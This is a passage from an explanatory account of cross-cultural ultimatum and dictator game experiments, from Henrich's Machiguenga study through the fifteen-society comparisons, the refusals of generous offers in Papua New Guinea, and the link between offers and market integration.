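Players also may not have treated the game as a single encounter with a stranger. Samuelson points out that people in small communities know they will meet again and often have little privacy, so they may play with their reputation in mind. Their choices would then be weak evidence of their preferences. Henrich had expected such ties to make people more generous, which makes the low offers more surprising. But the same ties could also make a responder reluctant to start a quarrel by refusing an offer.

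The villagers may not have been less generous than the students. If Machiguenga proposers expected responders to accept almost any offer, their position was much like that of proposers in a dictator game. Their average offer of 26% is close to the 28% average Engel found in dictator games, mostly in industrial societies. The two populations might therefore differ mainly in what responders will accept and what proposers expect of them, as in the example of two villages with different conventions. A dictator game in Camisea would have tested this, but Henrich didn't run one.

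Henrich returned the next summer with Natalie Smith, and they ran a different game that involved no refusals. Four players faced a pile of 20 soles, and each could secretly take up to five. The experimenters increased whatever was left by half and divided it equally among the four. Each sol left in the pile therefore returned only 0.375 soles to the player who left it, but 1.5 soles to the group. On average, the 21 Machiguenga players took 77% of what they could, compared with 57% for 64 American students. Similar shares of Machiguenga (38%) and Americans (33%) took the maximum. About a quarter of the Americans took nothing, but every Machiguenga player took something.

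This counts against the idea that the two populations differ only in their expectations about refusals. It doesn't fit easily with Henrich's account of Western influence either, because the three men with the most outside contact all took the maximum and explained that they had hoped the others would take little. If villagers had learned to split money equally with a partner through contact with missionaries and traders, these men had apparently not learned to hold back for the good of a group.

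### Attempts to repeat the result

Nobody seems to have repeated the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga. The second round of the larger project kept four of the populations from the first, but Ensminger and Henrich don't list the Machiguenga among them. The 2004 reanalysis is by Henrich and Smith themselves and uses the same 21 offers.

The closest thing to a replication is the Mapuche game, in which the same experimenter followed nearly the same procedure with 31 pairs. Proposers offered 34% on average, and responders refused only two offers. However, Mapuche responders told Henrich and Smith that low offers were unfair and that they had wanted to refuse, though most took the money. Ten of the 11 proposers who could explain their offers said they had feared a refusal. The Mapuche of Chile and the Machiguenga of Peru thus accepted low offers at similar rates, but only the Mapuche seemed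 to resent them, so a low refusal rate does not by itself show that a population has no norm against small shares.

Other researchers have since found low offers among the Quichua of Ecuador and the Hadza of Tanzania. But Barrett and Haley, in *Economic Game Behavior Among the Shuar*, note that the Ache and the Achuar, who also live in small groups and trade little, tended to offer close to half. Living in a small society with few markets is therefore not enough to explain the low offers in Camisea.

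## The first comparison of fifteen small-scale societies

The evidence of low offers in Camisea came from one researcher's work in one village. In November 1997, a research network of the MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, invited twelve experienced fieldworkers (ten anthropologists, an economist and a psychologist) and several behavioural economists to UCLA for three days to plan a wider test. They adapted games designed for university computer rooms so that people who could not read could play them in remote places. They met again two years later, after the fieldwork was done, to compare results.

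Henrich and colleagues describe fifteen societies in twelve countries: three groups of foragers, six of slash-and-burn gardeners, four of nomadic herders and two of small-scale farmers. Some resembled the Machiguenga closely enough to test whether the original result would replicate, while others lived very differently. The fifteen were not a random sample of small-scale societies.

Every fieldworker ran the ultimatum game, with 564 pairs in all. These include Henrich's original 21 Machiguenga pairs, whose results prompted the project. The stakes ranged from about one day's local wages to eight days' wages in Mongolia and ten in Lamalera, a whaling village in Indonesia. As in Camisea, the fieldworkers tested whether people understood the game and generally left out those who did not.

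### Offers and refusals

These are the results for ten of the groups, from the 2005 article:

| Group | Pairs | Average offer | Most common offer | Offers refused | Refusals of offers of 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | 19 | 57% | 50% | 4 of 20 invented offers | 3 of 8 invented offers |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 51 | 48% | 40% or 50% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 56 | 44% | 50% | 2 of 56 | none to refuse |
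| Shona (Zimbabwe) | 117 | 44% | 50% | 9 of 118 | 6 of 13 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 30 | 43% | 30% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Achuar (Ecuador) | 14 | 43% | 50% | 2 of 15 | 1 of 3 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 70 | 37% | 50% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 55 | 33% | 20% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 21 | 26% | 15% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Quichua (Ecuador) | 15 | 25% | 25% | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

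The published table lists 40% as the most common Aché offer, made by 22% of proposers, but according to the text, 79% offered either 40% or half. If the 22% and 79% figures are both correct, more than half of the proposers offered an equal split, which would make that the most common offer.

The text of the 2005 article also gives a range of 26% to 58% for average offers, although its table runs from 25% for the Quichua to 57% for Lamalera. The figures in the text probably come from the project's first short report, *In Search of Homo Economicus*, by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, which put Lamalera at 58%, the Quichua at 27% and the Machiguenga lowest at 26%. These one-point differences in the range do not affect the conclusion. Average offers in the four-city study and the Los Angeles control ran from 36% to 48%, so the field results extend well beyond the student range in both directions.

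Small samples account for some of this spread. The two Mongolian groups, the Torguud and the Kazakhs, had ten pairs each, and an average from ten offers could easily be off by several points. But the field studies averaged 38 pairs per group, compared with 29 in the four-city student study.

Refusals varied even more than offers. The Hadza refused 24% of all offers, slightly more than students in Pittsburgh did, and 43% of offers at or below 20% of the stake. The Au and their neighbours the Gnau refused offers above half about as readily as offers below it. The Tsimane, Aché, Quichua and Kazakhs refused no offers.

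Henrich and colleagues conclude that self-interest correctly predicts how responders behaved in about half of the societies, though it fails to do so for students. They list seven groups that refused fewer than 5% of offers, but acknowledge that in some of them nearly all offers were close to half, so responders had little reason to refuse. The evidence on very low offers is thin, because responders in the seven groups together received only 22 offers of 20% or less, ten of them in Camisea. The evidence is stronger for moderately low offers. Nearly half of the 70 offers to Tsimane responders and more than half of the 14 to Quichua responders were 30% or less, and they accepted every one.

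### Did proposers offer more than they needed to?

The researchers compared generous proposers' offers with the income-maximising offer, the one that would have earned the most on average, to find out whether these proposers were simply trying to avoid rejection.

Their example shows how a low offer can earn as much as a high one. If responders always accept 40%, a proposer who offers that keeps 60% every time. If they accept 10% two times in three, a proposer who offers 10% keeps 90% when the offer is accepted and nothing when it is rejected, which is also 60% on average. If responders accepted 10% more often than that, the low offer would earn more.

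For each group, the researchers fitted a curve showing how the chance of refusal fell as offers rose, and used it to calculate the income-maximising offer, the one that would earn the proposer the most on average. These estimates are rough because there were so few refusals. To see how much the results might vary if the experiment were repeated, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples from each group's offers and refusals and calculated the average offer and the income-maximising offer for each sample.

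The average offer was higher than the income-maximising offer in essentially every sample for the Achuar, Shona, Orma and Sangu herders (the Sangu are a Tanzanian people who both farm and keep cattle), and in more than 98% of samples for the Machiguenga and the Mapuche. Henrich and colleagues put the average Achuar offer at four times the income-maximising one. The two exceptions were the Hadza, whose average offer was higher in about 75% of samples, and the Sangu farmers, for whom the figure was about 40%. Proposers in both groups may simply have been maximising their income.

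The method yields no estimate for groups that rejected no offers, such as the Tsimane and the Quichua, though they would probably have accepted lower offers. It also yields no estimate for the Au and Gnau, because their responders did not prefer higher offers.

Economists would next suspect risk aversion. Someone who dislikes gambling may prefer a certain 60% of the stake to a two-thirds chance of 90%, even though the two are worth the same on average. A standard model assumes that a person values a sum of money *x* at *x* raised to a power *r*. If *r* is one, only the average matters. The further *r* falls below one, the more a person will give up for certainty.

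The researchers calculated how low *r* would have to be to make each group's average offer the best choice. Apart from the Hadza and the Sangu farmers, whose offers could be explained without risk aversion, the Shona came closest to a believable value. Their *r* would still have had to be about 0.13, which means that a proposer would be indifferent between four cents for certain and an even chance of keeping nine dollars. Nobody that cautious could farm or herd for a living. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had estimated an *r* of 0.81 from laboratory choices, and a person with that value would want about $3.80 in place of the same gamble.

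Fieldworkers gathered more direct evidence by asking the Mapuche and the Sangu to choose between real gambles. People's choices did not predict their offers, and both groups generally liked risk.

Pessimism about refusals does better. Proposers had never seen the pattern of refusals that the researchers later tabulated, and people who don't know the odds often act as if the odds were bad. Each of the 1,000 samples gives a slightly different picture of how responders behave, so the highest income-maximising offer among them is what a very pessimistic proposer might have chosen:

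| Group | Average offer | Best offer for the most pessimistic proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | 26% | 25% |
| Mapuche | 33.5% | 33% |
| Orma | 43% | 40% |
| Shona | 44% | 40% |
| Sangu herders | 41% | 33% |
| Achuar | 42% | 30% |

In the first four groups, proposers behaved almost as if they had guessed the highest offer anyone might refuse, assumed it would be refused, and offered slightly more. This pattern fits the Sangu herders less closely and the Achuar poorly. Mapuche proposers described similar reasoning to Henrich. Even some who offered more than half said they feared the rare spiteful person who would turn down an equal split. However, the fieldworkers did not systematically measure what proposers expected, so pessimism remains a guess that fits the offers. A wish to avoid the embarrassment or quarrel that a refusal might cause would fit them about as well.

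In a commentary published with the 2005 article, the philosophers Edouard Machery, Daniel Kelly and Stephen Stich treat the results as a clear case of fundamental moral disagreement. They argue that players in every society knew the same simple facts about the game and still divided the money differently, so they must have held different views of what is fair. But players did not all know how likely a refusal was, and two proposers who agree about fairness could make different offers if only one of them expects a low offer to be refused.

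### Ranking the societies

The researchers proposed that two factors might explain why groups differed, payoffs to cooperation and market integration. People who make a living by working in large teams need rules for sharing what the team produces, and may apply them to a windfall. People who often buy and sell may pick up general rules for dealing fairly with strangers.

The researchers had no common measurements of either dimension, so they used an unusual method that Abigail Barr, the economist who worked with the Shona, had suggested. For each dimension, the fieldworkers discussed what it meant and then stood in a line. Each compared the society they had studied with those of the people on either side and changed places if necessary, until nobody wanted to move. The whalers of Lamalera, who hunt in boats crewed by a dozen or more men, ranked highest for cooperation, and the Machiguenga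 and Tsimane, whose families support themselves, ranked lowest.

Societies with more trade also tended to have larger settlements and more decision-making above the household, so the researchers averaged the three ranks into one index, which they used as the market ranking in the final analysis. Before averaging, the correlation between the market and political rankings was 0.91. An association between offers and the index could therefore come from trade, settlement size, or political organization. Cooperation was almost unrelated to the market ranking (a correlation of 0.04), so its effect is easier to separate.

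A regression, which finds the weights that best predict one quantity from others, gave this formula, with offers as a fraction of the whole sum:

mean offer = 0.261 + 0.021 × cooperation rank + 0.012 × market rank

Lamalera ranked 7 for cooperation and 9 on the market index. The formula gives 0.261 + 0.147 + 0.108 = 0.516, or about 52%, and the real average was 57%. For the Machiguenga, with ranks of 1 and 4.5, it gives 0.261 + 0.021 + 0.054 = 0.336, or about 34%, when they actually offered 26%. It gets the order right but predicts a gap of 18 points where the true one was 31. The same sum for four other groups shows where it does well and badly:

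| Group | Cooperation rank | Market rank | Predicted offer | Actual offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aché | 6 | 5 | 45% | 48% |
| Orma | 2 | 9.25 | 41% | 44% |
| Achuar | 1 | 2.5 | 31% | 43% |
| Quichua | 1 | 2 | 31% | 25% |

The Achuar and the Quichua live in the same community in Ecuador and often intermarry. John Patton, who ran the games there, paired players at random across the two groups, so every proposer faced the same chance of refusal. The formula predicts practically the same offer for both groups, but their actual offers differed by 18 points. Neither the two dimensions nor the actual behaviour of responders explains this difference.

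The effects of both rankings were statistically significant (p = 0.011 for cooperation and 0.027 for the market index), and together they accounted for 47% of the variation between group averages. This is impressive for rankings that a dozen people made by rearranging themselves along a line. But group membership explained just 12% of the variation between individual offers.

The 47% figure is also uncertain. In 2001, Henrich and colleagues had reported 68%, using the market ranking alone and slightly different averages. With so few societies, modest revisions can change the result a lot. The published ranks also differ for the Shona, whose cooperation rank is 5 in the 2004 book and 1 in the 2005 article. Both print the same formula to three decimal places, so one of the two ranks is probably a misprint.

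Henrich and colleagues tested the formula by giving larger samples more weight, swapping each pair of neighbouring ranks in turn to imitate small mistakes, and allowing for curved relationships. Both effects remained under the first two checks, and adding curves improved the fit little or not at all. When they added the income-maximising offer as a third predictor, it contributed almost nothing, while the two rankings kept most of their strength. This suggests that proposers in more cooperative or commercial societies were not offering more merely because responders there refused more. The evidence is weak, however, because only nine groups had usable estimates of the income-maximising offer.

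None of these checks can establish causation, as the researchers acknowledge. The 2004 overview gives an example of how cause and effect could be reversed. People with a strong norm of sharing may choose to eat in public, where everyone can see who gets what. An observer who found generous offers in places with little privacy might then wrongly conclude that lack of privacy makes people generous. Terence Burnham and Robert Kurzban point out in their commentary that a link between markets and offers is open to very many interpretations because nobody can assign people to cultures at random.

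### Were the games really the same?

The 2001 report said that the fieldworkers had followed identical protocols, but the 2005 article lists eight ways in which their procedures differed. Some instructions described the money as given to the pair, others as given to the proposer. Some fieldworkers taught players in groups, others one at a time. Players received a fee for turning up in only seven of the societies.

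Three departures seem more serious. In Lamalera, Michael Alvard used packets of cigarettes because dividing cash might have looked like gambling. He also replaced the real offers with invented ones, from 10% to 50%, to see whether people would refuse low shares. The four refusals in the table are therefore responses to Alvard's invented offers and don't show how villagers would have treated their neighbours' actual offers. Among the Aché, Kim Hill explained the game by comparing it to how they divide the fat of a hunted animal, which is close to telling players that they are expected to share.

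Gerd and Thalia Gigerenzer note that people tend to share cigarettes, which may have made the whalers look more generous than they would have been with money. The researchers had already admitted in the 2004 book that they did not know whether the whalers would have made so many offers above half with cash. They added that the Aché share meat and honey scrupulously but not manioc or goods bought with money.

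The difficulty is worse for the regression than for the table. Lamalera and the Aché rank first and second for cooperation, and they also made the two highest average offers. These are the groups in which an unusual medium or explanation might have encouraged sharing, and none of the three published checks leaves them out. However, Patton invited Achuar and Quichua players to a *minga*, the local word for a gathering to do cooperative work. The Quichua still made the lowest offers of all, so a hint of cooperation in the set-up was not enough to make them generous.

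Richard Sosis, an anthropologist who had run similar experiments in Israel, makes the fullest case that the methods affected the results. He and Bradley Ruffle had found that members of kibbutzim, Israeli communal settlements, cooperated less than students. But the kibbutz members had made appointments a week ahead and expected to earn something, while the experimenters had stopped students in a hallway. When Sosis and Ruffle removed this difference in recruitment, the difference in cooperation disappeared. In one session of another experiment, pizza arrived early and Sosis let the players eat together before the game. Players in that session showed significantly more trust than those in any other.

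Sosis ranked the fifteen societies by average offer and saw signs that offers were higher where players had gathered and talked beforehand. The published figures support this. The mean of the group averages is about 47% for the four groups whose players waited together and could talk (Lamalera, the Aché, the Au and the Gnau), compared with about 35% for the four whose players learned the game only one by one or at home (the Hadza, the Mapuche, the Torguud and the Kazakhs). That 12-point gap is as large as the formula's estimated effect of moving from the bottom of the cooperation ranking to the top. The two explanations are hard to separate because the groups that talked also included the two most cooperative. Sosis thinks such biases call for caution but does not think they overturn the main findings.

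The researchers reply that the same fieldworker often got different results with the same procedure. Henrich's average offers ranged from 26% in Camisea to 48% in Los Angeles, and Patton's were 25% and 43% within one community. This is their best argument, since neither the experimenter nor the script can explain those gaps. It does not work for every site, however, because Francisco Gil-White found almost identical offers among the Torguud and the Kazakhs, who differ greatly in culture and history. Sosis observes that the two groups may really play alike, or a shared method may have hidden a difference.

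Their other main reply is that students hardly react to changes of this kind. Describing the game as a seller naming a price, for instance, moves the average offer by about ten points. Deliberate interventions, such as making players earn the proposer's role, have larger effects, but no fieldworker would introduce one by accident. The economist Vernon Smith accepts much of this in another commentary, but notes that he and his colleagues had earlier shifted undergraduates' average offers between 28% and 44% with such treatments. He warns that what an experimenter considers neutral may not be neutral to the players.

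Even if cigarettes added ten points to offers in Lamalera, the whalers would still have offered 47% without them, some 20 points more than the Machiguenga. Errors of that size need not overturn the finding that societies differ, but they might invalidate the formula that explains the differences, because it depends on where each of a small number of groups falls.

The experimenter's presence is harder to allow for. The Gigerenzers point out that the experimenter is a third party to the game, since a responder who refuses an offer in effect hands the money back to them. In a pilot study in Mongolia, several players believed that accepting an offer meant taking money from the experimenter, and others did not believe they would be paid at all. Gil-White discarded those games and taught the rules again with much more repetition. Across the whole project, average offers showed no consistent relation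 to how long the fieldworker had lived with the group, but the researchers do not rule out that differences between experimenters caused some of the differences between societies.

Knowledge of the game results may also have biased the rankings. The fieldworkers ranked the societies before they began the joint analysis, but they had already run the games, so each presumably knew at least how their own group had played. Someone who had just watched people make generous offers might remember them as more cooperative. The anthropologist Eric Alden Smith calls the estimates subjective and doubts that the pattern is robust, partly because comparisons within single societies so often failed to show it. The researchers reply that Allen Johnson, an outside expert who had not seen the results, ranked the societies for political complexity and agreed closely with Henrich, who had seen them (a correlation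 of 0.9). But political complexity is only one of the three parts of the market index, and nobody made a blind ranking of cooperation, which had the larger effect. Swapping neighbouring ranks doesn't address this bias either, because it simulates random errors, whereas knowledge of the results would push the ranks in one direction.

Henrich and colleagues' own explanation of the results also makes the differences in procedure harder to dismiss. They suggest that people faced with a strange game ask what familiar situation it resembles, then do what would be right in that situation. Ken Binmore, one of the game theorists who simulated learning in the ultimatum game, agrees in a commentary that inexperienced players begin with whatever social norm the set-up brings to mind. If so, a packet of cigarettes or a talk about dividing meat could change which norm comes to mind in one society but not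 in another. Evidence that American students ignore such details would then be a poor guide to how Aché hunters respond. The researchers concede this in a note and call such an interaction between culture and method an important kind of cultural variation in its own right.

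## Generous offers refused in Papua New Guinea

Some responders among the Au and the Gnau, two neighbouring peoples of Papua New Guinea, turned down offers of more than half the money. People may make choices like this, which make no sense as bargaining, if they treat a strange game like a familiar situation.

### The first games

The anthropologist David Tracer ran the ultimatum game in June and July 1998 in two villages, Au-speaking Anguganak and Gnau-speaking Bogasip. *Market integration, reciprocity and fairness in rural Papua New Guinea* (Tracer, 2004) describes the villages as culturally similar. People in both live by foraging and gardening and take part in elaborate systems of exchange, but those in Anguganak have more schooling and use cash more.

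Each pair divided real money worth about 1.4 days' pay, so responders who refused an offer gave up money they could have taken home. Au proposers offered 43% on average and Gnau proposers 38%. Responders refused eight of the 30 Au offers and ten of the 25 Gnau offers. According to Henrich and colleagues' counts, only four of these 18 refused offers were for 20% or less, and responders refused offers above half about as often as offers below half, though that comparison rests on a small number of decisions.

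Nobody interviewed the players afterwards, so the usual explanation for the refusals comes from what anthropologists knew about gifts in the region.

### Gifts that create debts

Henrich and colleagues proposed an explanation based on gift-giving, which Hennig-Schmidt, Li and Yang (2004) summarise in *Why People Reject Advantageous Offers*. People in these societies seek status by giving gifts, and accepting a gift, even an unsolicited one, creates a strong obligation to repay it.

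If a man gives his neighbour a pig she didn't ask for, she owes him something of similar value. He can ask for repayment when she has no pig to spare, or ask for something she would rather not give, such as her help in a quarrel. If she can't repay him, she loses standing in the village. A larger gift carries more risk, so she may be better off declining it.

This is a sensible way to treat a real gift, but it is harder to apply to the game. The players didn't know who their partners were and played only once, so no proposer could have collected the debt. The villagers may not have believed the game was anonymous. Au and Gnau players waited together and could talk, so they may have expected to find out eventually who had given what. Or they may have known that nobody could collect but felt uneasy anyway, because every large gift they had received before had come with an obligation. Tracer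 leans toward this second explanation. He gives local beliefs about reciprocity, generosity and indebtedness about as much weight as differences in market integration, and adds that the villagers weren't used to impersonal transactions.

The comparison with gifts is also imperfect because a giver whose pig is declined keeps the pig, whereas a proposer whose offer of 70% is refused loses the remaining 30% too. A responder who worries about relations with other villagers might consider this a worse offence than declining a gift. Fear of debt also explains only the refusal of large offers, but the Au and Gnau refused small ones too, presumably for more ordinary reasons such as resentment.

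### The Sursurunga, and the Au again

The project's second round of games added another society from Papua New Guinea, partly to see whether Tracer's result would repeat. The Sursurunga, about 4,000 people on the island of New Ireland, grow most of their own food and buy about a quarter of their calories, mainly as rice. In *Economic Experimental Game Results from the Sursurunga of New Ireland*, Bolyanatz describes games played there in 2003. The stake was ten one-kina coins, a good day's wage. This time the researchers used the strategy method, with eleven possible offers.

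Tracer's Au played the new version as well. Barr, Wallace and colleagues (2009), in *Homo Æqualis*, report the lowest and the highest offer that responders in each society would accept. These are the averages for five of the groups:

| Group | Average offer | Lowest acceptable offer | Highest acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sursurunga (Papua New Guinea) | 51% | 37% | 83% |
| Accra (Ghana) | 44% | 13% | 88% |
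| Sanquianga (Colombia) | 48% | 12% | 88% |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 44% | 20% | 93% |
| Emory University students (United States) | 41% | 21% | 100% |

Sursurunga proposers were unusually generous for people who trade little. Their average offer was the highest in the project, although their most common offer was exactly half. Sursurunga responders were the least willing to accept large offers. A figure of 100% means that every responder would accept an offer of the whole sum.

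The Au average of 93% is harder to interpret because it could mean that about four of the 30 responders refused every offer above half, or that about 21 refused only an offer of the whole sum. Either way, no Au responder refused an even split.

Among the Sursurunga, eight of 29 responders (28%) refused an even split, by far the highest rate in the project. Most of the eight wanted more, so their refusals aren't further evidence that people there dislike generous offers. Four would accept only the full ten kina, and all four gave much the same reason, that they wanted all or nothing. They were close relatives and somewhat on the margins of village life, and the one man among them was a well-known hothead. Two of the four thought this would earn them the most money, which suggests that they hadn't understood the game.

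Of the other four, one man realised almost at once that he had misunderstood. A woman said she wanted more than half but accepted only offers below half. One of the last two thought the proposer was entitled to slightly more than half, and the other gave the same answers because he wanted the larger share for himself.

The four relatives account for much of the high threshold. Without them, the average lowest acceptable offer falls from 37% to about 27%. They don't explain the refusals of large offers, because each would have accepted 100%. Leaving them out lowers the average highest acceptable offer from 83% to about 80%.

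### Shame, pity and a feast

The Sursurunga had a chance to explain themselves, unlike the Au and Gnau players of 1998. Bolyanatz asked responders how they would have felt if the proposer had given them all ten kina, and quotes ten of the answers. People said they would feel ashamed, sorry for the other person, or worried that the other person would have nothing. Three said they would be happy but would also feel some shame or pity. None of the ten mentioned having to repay anything.

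These answers fit a dislike of inequality better than a fear of debt. They are weak evidence, though, because people were asked about the most extreme offer possible, and only after the game, when they may have been looking for respectable reasons.

Everyday life among the Sursurunga supports both readings. When a man repays a gift of pork, he cuts a piece exactly as large as the original, using the rib of a palm frond as a record of its size. A smaller piece would make him look mean, and a larger one would make the other person uncomfortable. Bolyanatz sees this as part of a general rule of even exchange, under which people dislike receiving too much as well as too little.

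But the Sursurunga also use lavish generosity to put pressure on rivals. In 1998 a woman flew into a rage because her husband had borrowed her flip-flops, and in the quarrel that followed she swung a bush knife half-heartedly at her mother-in-law. The two women were barely civil for weeks. Then the mother-in-law's family held a *gomgom*, a feast meant to apply this kind of pressure, with three pigs and an invitation to the whole village. The younger woman went and ate, which meant she had to end the feud or ruin her reputation. If she had stayed away, everyone would have seen that she was the one keeping it going.

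Bolyanatz thinks this kind of aggressive generosity is why some responders refused very high offers. The feast shows how a gift can put the person who receives it under an obligation, but it worked because everyone knew who had paid for the pigs and who had eaten them. An anonymous proposer can't create that kind of obligation.

### Refusals in Russia, China and elsewhere

Refusals of generous offers are also fairly common in places with no *gomgom*. In the second round of the project, the average highest acceptable offer was below 100% in nine of the 14 societies with complete data. Wage workers in Accra, Ghana, and people in the fishing communities of Sanquianga, Colombia, were less willing than the Au to accept large offers, so Melanesian gift exchange alone can't explain these refusals.

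Bahry and Wilson (2006), in *Confusion or fairness in the field?*, found something similar in two multi-ethnic republics of Russia, Tatarstan and Sakha. Almost as many responders refused both low and high offers as refused only low ones, the usual pattern. Proposers seem to have expected this, since an unusually large share offered exactly half. Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues, citing the study before it was published, say that 56% of responders refused some offer after accepting a lower one. That figure may include irregular answers as well as refusals of both low and high offers.

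The same review mentions a game that a German newspaper invited its readers to play, in which 97 of 1,035 refused both low and high offers. In a Dutch panel, 41% of 355 responders gave answers that didn't follow a simple threshold. Researchers who ask only for a minimum acceptable offer can't detect either pattern.

Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues also ran the most informative experiment on why people do it. At Sichuan University in Chengdu, students played in groups, usually of three, and had to agree on their answers while a camera recorded the discussion. Of the 36 responder groups, 19 refused at least one offer above half. The researchers then had two people independently sort the reasons in the transcripts:

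| Reason discussed | Groups, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Concern for the other side, or for a balanced outcome | 11 |
| A rule of the group's own, such as playing rock, paper, scissors | 10 |
| Proposers would never offer so much | 8 |
| Emotional, ethical or moral reasons, such as a bad conscience | 3 |
| Unlucky or unpleasant numbers | 2 |
| Fear of having to repay a gift | 0 |

The researchers had expected groups to mention obligation as a reason for refusing, because large gifts create strong obligations in China too, and had set up a category for it. No group mentioned it. Some suspected a trick, and one student compared a very large offer to cake falling from heaven, which could only be a ploy.

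To test whether the groups had refused generous offers to look good on camera, the researchers repeated the game with people who answered alone and unobserved. Of these 89 people, 38 still refused some offer above half (43%, although the paper reports 47%). Fear of looking greedy in front of classmates or a camera therefore can't be the main reason for the refusals, though people may also want to seem decent in their own eyes.

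### Telling the explanations apart

CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* gives both a dislike of inequality and a fear of social debt as reasons for the refusals in Papua New Guinea. A simple experiment could distinguish between them. If a machine drew the offer at random and both players knew it, the responder would owe nobody anything. Responders who fear debt should then accept large offers, while those who dislike being far ahead of someone else should still refuse them.

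Barr and colleagues show that a strong enough dislike of inequality would lead a responder to refuse both very low and very high offers. They found refusals of high offers mainly in societies where people also gave a lot in the dictator game, as expected if the same preference lay behind both. The Chengdu experiment fits this explanation less well. In one version, a refusal left the proposer with eight of the 20 tokens and the responder with none. A group that disliked inequality should have accepted 12 tokens, because refusing would widen the gap from four tokens to eight. Refusing would still narrow the gap for the very largest offers, but seven of the 12 groups refused some offer above half, as many as in the ordinary game. Only three of those seven talked about concern for the other side, compared with six of seven in the ordinary game, though with so few groups the difference could be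 chance.

Confusion explains some of the answers. In Chengdu, groups that made up their own rules were more likely to accept and refuse offers in no recognisable order, and several Sursurunga responders lost track of what they were doing. If confusion were the main cause, people who had trouble learning the game should have made more odd refusals. But Bolyanatz found that responders who refused an even split had needed about as many practice examples as those who accepted it. The same comparison for people who refused 80% or 90% would be more useful.

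The strategy method may also encourage refusals, because a responder who is sure that nobody will offer 90% can refuse it without expecting to lose money, as a polite gesture or a way of feeling fair. Eight of the Chengdu groups did say that such offers were unlikely. Giving people real generous offers tests this explanation. Tracer did so unintentionally, and some Au and Gnau responders still refused. A few of the American and Japanese students in the four-city study also turned down real offers above half.

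Researchers have examined suspicion less than the other explanations. A villager who gets an improbably large offer from an unknown neighbour, through a foreigner handing out money, might reasonably suspect a catch. If suspicion explains the refusals, people should refuse less often after they have played one game, received their money and seen that nobody asked for it back.

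## The second comparison and the link with markets

The Sursurunga games were part of a second round of experiments, which the team designed in 2002 to fix weaknesses in the first. At the first planning meeting, fieldworkers had raised so many practical objections to a common procedure that the organisers settled for guidelines. Ensminger and Henrich later called this a mistake, though probably a necessary one when nobody knew whether the games would work at remote sites. In the second round, everyone used the same script. The team also replaced the anthropologists' rankings of their societies with something fieldworkers could measure.

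### What changed

*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues, 2010) analysed games played by 2,148 people in 15 populations, ten of them new to the project. Fieldworkers drew random samples of adults, taught each player individually and tested their understanding before play. The stake was one day's local wage everywhere, but had been as high as ten days' wages in the project's first round. Every player also received a fifth of the stake for turning up.

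Most populations played three games: the dictator game, the ultimatum game with the strategy method, and the third-party punishment game. In the last game, the third player could pay one of their five coins to make the proposer lose three. If a proposer gave away one coin out of ten and was punished, the proposer ended with six coins, the other player with one and the third player with four.

To measure market integration, fieldworkers estimated what percentage of each household's calories was bought rather than grown, hunted or fished. The researchers regard a norm as a property of a group, and a household's purchases vary from day to day, so they averaged the figures for each community. They also recorded each player's religion and the size of each community.

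| Population | Main livelihood | Purchased calories | Christian or Muslim | Average community size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza (Tanzania) | foraging | 0% | 0% | 43 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | gardening, foraging | 1% | 100% | 309 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | gardening, foraging | 7% | 100% | 314 |
| Yasawa (Fiji) | gardening, fishing | 21% | 100% | 109 |
| Shuar (Ecuador) | gardening | 22% | 76% | 498 |
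| Sursurunga (Papua New Guinea) | gardening | 24% | 100% | 186 |
| Gusii (Kenya) | farming, wage work | 28% | 100% | 4,063 |
| Maragoli (Kenya) | farming, wage work | 43% | 100% | 3,843 |
| Dolgan and Nganasan (Siberia) | hunting, fishing, wage work | 63% | 59% | 612 |
| Samburu (Kenya) | herding | 69% | 66% | 2,000 |
| Isanga village (Tanzania) | farming, wage work | 70% | 99% | 1,500 |
| Orma (Kenya) | herding | 72% | 100% | 125 |
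| Sanquianga (Colombia) | fishing | 82% | 84% | 1,931 |
| Accra (Ghana) | wage work | 100% | 97% | 44 (workers per firm) |
| Missouri (United States) | wage work | 100% | 100% | 1,813 |

Purchased calories are a clearly better measure than the earlier rankings. They can be compared between Siberia and Fiji, and a fieldworker who remembers generous players can't easily inflate them. But they measure how much food people buy, which is only loosely related to how often people deal with strangers. A family that has bought rice from the same shopkeeper for twenty years gets the same score as one that buys the same amount from somebody new every week.

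### Offers and market integration

Offers rose with market integration in all three games. The researchers predicted each player's offer from the community's market integration and the player's religion, while controlling for age, sex, schooling, income, wealth, household size and community size. These are their estimates, in percentage points of the stake:

| Game | Change in offer for 20 more points of market integration | Change in offer for a Christian or Muslim player |
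|---|---|---|
| Dictator | +3.4 | +6.4 |
| Ultimatum | +2.0 | +10.4 |
| Third-party punishment | +2.2 | +0.5 |

The market estimates are statistically significant in every game. For religion, only the ultimatum estimate is clearly so.

The predicted dictator offer is 17 percentage points higher in a community that buys all its food than in one that buys none, and belonging to a world religion adds another 6.4, for a total of about 23. Average dictator offers in the 15 populations ranged from 26% to 47%, so the predicted difference is about as large as the whole observed range. The corresponding totals are about 20 points in the ultimatum game and 11 in the third-party game.

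The formula is much worse at predicting what a particular person will do. It accounts for 10% of the variation between individual dictator offers and 14% between individual ultimatum offers. Two people in the same village, with the same market integration, can easily make offers that differ by more than the average Tsimane and Missourian offers do.

Average offers are easier to predict than individual ones because individual differences cancel out. Market integration alone accounts for 52% of the variation in average dictator offers across the 15 populations (a correlation of 0.72). The correlation is imprecisely estimated, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 1.0.

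The Au and the Sursurunga are the main exceptions, since both made fairly high offers but buy little food. Adding the Sursurunga had left New Guinea overrepresented, so Henrich and colleagues repeated the calculation leaving out one or the other. Market integration accounted for 58% of the variation without the Sursurunga and 71% without the Au. The check was reasonable, but removing an exception usually strengthens a correlation, so the 52% figure, which includes both societies, is the better one to use.

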